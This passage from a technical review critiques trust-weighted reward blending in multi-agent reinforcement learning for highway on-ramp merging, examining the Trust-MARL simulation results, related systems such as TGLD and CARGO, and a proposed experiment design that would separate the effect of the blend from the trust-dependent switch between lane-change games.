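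In principle, rescaling or shifting everyone's rewards does not change which action is best under an ordinary blend with a fixed cooperation weight. It also would not affect trust based on a yes-or-no judgement, as long as the judgement stayed the same. However, a fixed bonus for cooperating would have less influence as rewards grew.

All of this assumes that everyone's rewards change in the same way, as they did in these experiments. If only one vehicle's rewards doubled, its gains and losses would count twice as much in its neighbours' cooperative rewards. DRIVE also relies on truthful replies, so a neighbour that reports a false difference can impose an undeserved penalty.

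## The highway-merging experiments on a trust-weighted blend

Pan and colleagues tested Trust-MARL in a traffic simulator, where automated vehicles had to make room for others joining a highway from a ramp. Their results are the most direct evidence on a reward blend whose weight depends on trust. But the vehicles also used trust to decide how to negotiate lane changes, and the experiments never separate the two uses.

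### The simulated highway

The experiments used SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually. The road was 10 km long, with two lanes and one ramp. Between 300 and 900 vehicles entered per hour, a fifth of them from the ramp, and the share of automated vehicles was 0, 30, 70 or 100%. Each combination ran for an hour of warm-up and five hours of measurement, with ten random seeds.

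The traffic that Pan and colleagues call high density, 900 vehicles per hour, is light for two lanes. Under the formula that their simulated human drivers follow, one lane can carry about 2,100 vehicles per hour. Past the ramp, 900 vehicles per hour over two lanes is one vehicle every eight seconds in each lane. At the desired speed of 30 m/s, the 10 km should take 333 seconds, but the best average travel time in this setting was 700 seconds, an average speed of about 14 m/s. Something other than traffic volume must have slowed the vehicles, perhaps stoppages after collisions or hesitant merging. The gains from Trust-MARL may therefore depend on whatever caused these delays.

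### The learner and the lane-change game

The vehicles learned with a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, a method that reuses stored experience, here 100,000 records, and gives an agent a bonus for varying its actions. Pan and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated the stored rewards when trust changed. If they did not, some vehicles may have learned from rewards based on outdated cooperation weights.

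Training went from easy to hard. It began with 300 vehicles per hour, all automated, then added human drivers, then more traffic, and ended with random mixtures of both. The policy chose an acceleration and whether to keep or change lanes.

A separate module treated each lane change as a game between two vehicles. If trust was at or above the threshold of 0.4, the two played a cooperative game, where they could make a binding agreement and each maximised a joint payoff. That payoff weighted efficiency and comfort at 0.3 each and two kinds of lane-changing benefit at 0.2 each. Below the threshold, a vehicle estimated how likely the other was to accelerate, hold its speed, brake or change lanes, then picked the action with the best expected payoff for itself.

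Trust in a stranger starts at 0.5, which is enough for the module to use the cooperative game, but the blend gives cooperation a weight of only 0.17 at that level. Most neighbours on a highway are strangers, so the module could produce a lot of cooperation there while the blend produced very little.

Pan and colleagues are less clear about how the module treated human drivers. They first say that the choice of game depends on trust alone, but then add that a cooperative game forms only after another automated vehicle replies to an invitation. Human drivers cannot reply, so on this description trusting them would not affect the game.

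### Results against three other controllers

Pan and colleagues compared Trust-MARL with three alternatives. In the first, vehicles followed fixed merging rules. In the second, vehicles learned separately without explicit cooperation. The third, which they call Trust-Sensitive HVs, used trust and game theory but no learning. The first three columns of results are for traffic of 900 vehicles per hour, all automated.

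| Controller | Collision rate | Travel time | Jerk | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.2% | 780 s | 1.5 m/s³ | over 1,000 s |
| Separate learners | 4% | – | – | 820 s |
| Trust and games, no learning | 3.2% | – | – | 610 s |
| Trust-MARL | 2.5% | 700 s | 0.8 m/s³ | 410 s |

Compared with fixed rules, Trust-MARL halved collisions and cut travel time by a tenth and jerk by almost half. At 180 merges per hour, ten five-hour runs contain about 9,000 merges, so the collision rates correspond to about 470 collisions under fixed rules and 225 under Trust-MARL, a difference too large to be chance.

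However, most of the improvement over human driving did not require trust. With only human drivers, 10.5% of merges ended in a collision. Automated vehicles with fixed rules reduced this to 5.2%, and vehicles that used trust and games but no learning reduced it to 3.2%. Trust-MARL lowered the rate by another 0.7 percentage points.

Even the best rate would mean four or five collisions an hour at a single ramp, which no road authority would accept. Some of these events may be near misses, because Pan and colleagues use "collision" and "conflict" interchangeably. The self-interested reward has no separate term for collisions, so the blend could reduce them only indirectly, for instance by encouraging vehicles to leave larger gaps.

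Recovery time is how long traffic on the main road took to return to 90% of its earlier flow after the automated share dropped from 70% to 30%. Pan and colleagues present it as a measure of adaptability. With their smoothing factor of 0.6, trust adjusts after one or two acts, so most of the 410 seconds was probably spent clearing congestion.

In a final test, demand varied over six hours, peaking at 1,000 vehicles per hour on the main road and 250 on the ramp. For the first 90 minutes, Trust-MARL got 10–15% more vehicles through the bottleneck than the next-best controller. The other controllers included a cooperative soft actor-critic learner without the trust mechanism, and the comparison with it is the closest to a test of trust against ordinary cooperation. But removing the trust mechanism also removes the switch between games, and Pan and colleagues do not report how much weight this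 learner gave its neighbours' rewards.

Later in the same test, flow on the main road fell towards zero about 15 minutes earlier with Trust-MARL than with the other methods. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Trust-MARL vehicles used up the available gaps sooner. The road may also have emptied sooner because more vehicles had already got through.

### Was it the blend or the switch between games?

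A reward affects a vehicle only during training, and the policy does not receive trust as an input. A change in trust can therefore directly alter a trained vehicle's driving only through the lane-change module.

Pan and colleagues attribute their results to vehicles continually adjusting their willingness to yield as trust changes, which they say prevents harsh braking when a neighbour behaves erratically. If so, the module is the more likely cause. But the blend may instead have made vehicles more considerate towards everyone, as a fixed weight would.

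The training curves do not settle the matter either. Trust-MARL reached a higher reward than four standard learning methods, and Pan and colleagues state that all of them used the same reward structure. If this means they all learned from the blended reward, Trust-MARL's advantage must come from something else. If the other methods learned from an unblended reward, the scores are not comparable, because a change in trust can raise a blended reward even if the driving stays the same.

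### An ablation with contradictory numbers

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Pan and colleagues tested four versions in dense traffic and reported these percentages, which they label reductions relative to fixed rules.

| Version | Collision rate | Travel time | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game module only | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Learning only | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
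| Learning and game module | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Full Trust-MARL | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

If these are reductions, the full system performed worst on every measure, and each added part made the results worse. The accompanying text presents the same numbers as a success, describing collisions as falling *to* 1.2% but travel time and jerk as falling *by* 3.8% and 7.4%. On that reading, the full system has the fewest collisions but the smallest reductions in travel time and jerk.

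Neither reading fits the main results, where travel time fell by 10% and jerk by 47% with full automation. A lower automated share in the ablation could explain its smaller reductions, but would make its 1.2% collision rate harder to explain, since the rate in the main experiment never fell below 2.5% in dense traffic. The labels or the numbers must contain an error, and the published table is not enough to tell which.

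If the collision column shows collision rates, the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.2% when trust was added. With 9,000 merges per version, two equally safe systems would typically differ by about 0.17 percentage points by chance, so the 0.3-point gap is only weak evidence that adding trust reduced collisions.

A more basic problem is that comparing these versions could not show whether the blend helped, even if the table's numbers were correct. Adding trust to the "learning and game module" version introduces the trust-dependent weight and the trust-dependent switch at the same time. No version has the blend without the game module, and none has a fixed cooperation weight.

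### Putting trust in the payoff

A month later, the same group published a second merging system that uses trust without a learned policy. *TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how far a human driver trusts the automated vehicle, rather than how far the vehicle trusts the driver. The vehicle's payoff includes safety, efficiency, comfort and a two-part trust term.

The first part rewards consideration, measured as the probability that the driver behind will respond favourably to the vehicle's manoeuvre, given that driver's own payoffs. If the driver gains 1 unit by letting the vehicle in, the probability is 0.73. If a more abrupt manoeuvre means the driver loses 1 unit by letting it in, the probability falls to 0.27. The second part rewards predictability, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the vehicle's two most likely actions. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give a score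 of 0.5, while 0.45 and 0.4 give only 0.05.

Under this approach, a ramp vehicle does not have to earn trust before it gets help, as it does under Trust-MARL's rule. The consideration term applies from the start, regardless of favours already received. For the same reason, it does not protect considerate vehicles from a driver who exploits them.

The estimate of the driver's trust is less convincing. The program predicts many possible paths for the driver and labels each one as moving forward, dropping back or uncertain. Estimated trust is the share of paths not labeled uncertain. This is closer to a measure of decisiveness, because a driver who is clearly speeding up to close the gap counts as just as trusting as one who is clearly making room. If 60 of 100 paths go forward and 30 drop back, estimated trust is 0.9, even though it is unclear whether the driver will yield.

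Pan and colleagues tested this system with 36 people in a driving simulator, half of them aggressive drivers and half defensive. Each person filled in a trust questionnaire after the merge, and based on their answers, 21 were in a high-trust group and 15 in a low-trust group. Among defensive drivers, the smallest time gap during the merge had a median of 2.44 seconds with high trust and went as low as 0.84 seconds with low trust. Because people answered afterwards, an uncomfortable merge may have caused the low trust rather than the reverse.

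Comparing versions with and without the trust mechanism gave clearer results than Trust-MARL's ablation. Average speeds were 13–15 m/s with trust and 11–13 m/s without it (p < 0.001), and peak jerk was lower with trust (p = 0.002). The smallest time gap did not change significantly (p = 0.157), and there were no collisions. This is decent evidence that the mechanism as a whole made merging faster and smoother. It provides little evidence about a reward blend, because these vehicles calculated their manoeuvres from a game rather than learning from rewards.

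### Fixed weights and newer merging systems

Earlier merging experiments compare selfish vehicles with vehicles that place a fixed weight on others, a comparison that Trust-MARL lacks. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) designed a merge that succeeds only if all the automated vehicles on the highway work together. They report more successful merges and better traffic flow with altruistic vehicles, and found that the best weight lies between selfishness and selflessness. Their scenario favours altruism by design, since no single vehicle can open the gap.

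Valiente and colleagues then varied how aggressive the human drivers were. Their altruistic and selfish vehicles differed in how much weight they gave to others' rewards. They measured the benefit of altruism in crashes and distance travelled, which changing the weight cannot inflate by itself. The benefit grew as the human drivers became more aggressive, even though aggressive drivers do not reciprocate. In this scenario, the altruistic vehicles were helping a third party to merge and could protect it by slowing the aggressive drivers down. Setting the weight by trust might have removed this benefit by making the vehicles disregard everyone near an aggressive driver.

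The mix of drivers can also matter more than the controller. In the same study, an earlier altruistic controller crashed in 1.1% of runs among conservative drivers and in 14.8% among aggressive ones. Altruistic vehicles trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues suggest these vehicles had learned to rely on other drivers to make room. Vehicles trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted better.

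More recent merging systems have added components or dropped trust. *Trust-Based Multi-Agent Framework for On-Ramp Merging Integrating Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) combines trust-based learning, a language model that coordinates vehicles across a region, and a retrieval system that supplies relevant driving examples. The extra components make the effect of trust even harder to identify.

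Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, base the cooperative reward on causal estimates of how much each vehicle's actions helped or harmed the others and how much each vehicle added to the team's result. They also hold vehicles responsible for risk beyond that of a safe reference policy. A highway vehicle can therefore get credit for helping a ramp vehicle that has never helped it. In dense simulated traffic, the success rate was 66% higher and the crash rate 56% lower than those of the best competing method on each measure. These gains come from the whole system, which also includes a model of future risk and a check on the safety of policy updates.

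### An experiment that would isolate the blend

To find out whether trust improves a blend, a researcher would train otherwise identical vehicles with different rules for the cooperation weight:

| Rule | Cooperation weight | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | how vehicles drive without altruism |
| Fixed | several constants, including the average weight under the trust rule | the effect of the amount of altruism |
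| Learned | adjusted in training, as in CoPO | whether tuning the weight is enough |
| Trust-set | rises and falls with trust in each neighbour | the effect of responding to behaviour |
| Shuffled trust | copied from another vehicle's trust record | whether the trust estimate carries useful information |

The shuffled rule is worth the extra computing time because it gives vehicles weights that vary as much as under the trust rule but are unrelated to how their neighbours behave. If it worked equally well, any benefit of the trust rule would come from the size or variability of the weights.

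All the vehicles, including the selfish ones, should use the same learning method and receive the trust estimate as an input, because a selfish vehicle might also drive better with information about which neighbours tend to make room. The lane-change module should be off at first. A second round could test the fixed and trust-set weights with each of two versions of the module, one that always plays the cooperative game and one that switches with trust. These four combinations would separate the effects of the two uses of trust that Pan and colleagues tested together.

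The other drivers matter just as much, since the main reason to make the weight depend on trust is to protect against defectors. The table uses the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3 to give an idea of what to expect. It shows the long-run reward per round for agents following each rule, when they meet partners at random and stay with each for a long time. Defectors never help. The trust rule uses Trust-MARL's smoothing factor and threshold, with a starting trust of 0.6.

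| Share of defectors | Selfish | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Trust-set, no mistakes | Trust-set, rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When agents make no mistakes, the trust rule does better than the fixed weight if there are any defectors. When agents make rare mistakes, faithful partners spend half their time defecting on each other, and the trust rule does better only if more than half the population are defectors. A smaller smoothing factor would avoid most of this loss, so the experiment should test several values. Trust-MARL's tests included no drivers who set out to exploit others.

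The experiments should be scored on the unblended reward, along with collisions, travel time and jerk. Results for trained vehicles and defectors should be reported separately, because helping a defector still raises the total reward. With 50% defectors, the average reward across the whole population is 1 per round with the fixed weight and 0.5 with the trust rule and no mistakes. Judged by the total alone, trust would appear harmful, even though it doubles the reward of the agents that use it.

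Some of the defectors should also be able to learn. Against defectors that never change, the trust rule can only limit its users' losses. If selfish drivers learned to make room to get help later, trust would also raise the total reward. The experiment should therefore include encounters long enough for vehicles to return favours, such as slow queues, as well as brief ones at the ramp.

Each rule would need many separate training runs, because training details alone changed success rates by more than 20 percentage points in one of CoPO's tests. Testing a single trained policy on ten traffic seeds would not capture that variation.
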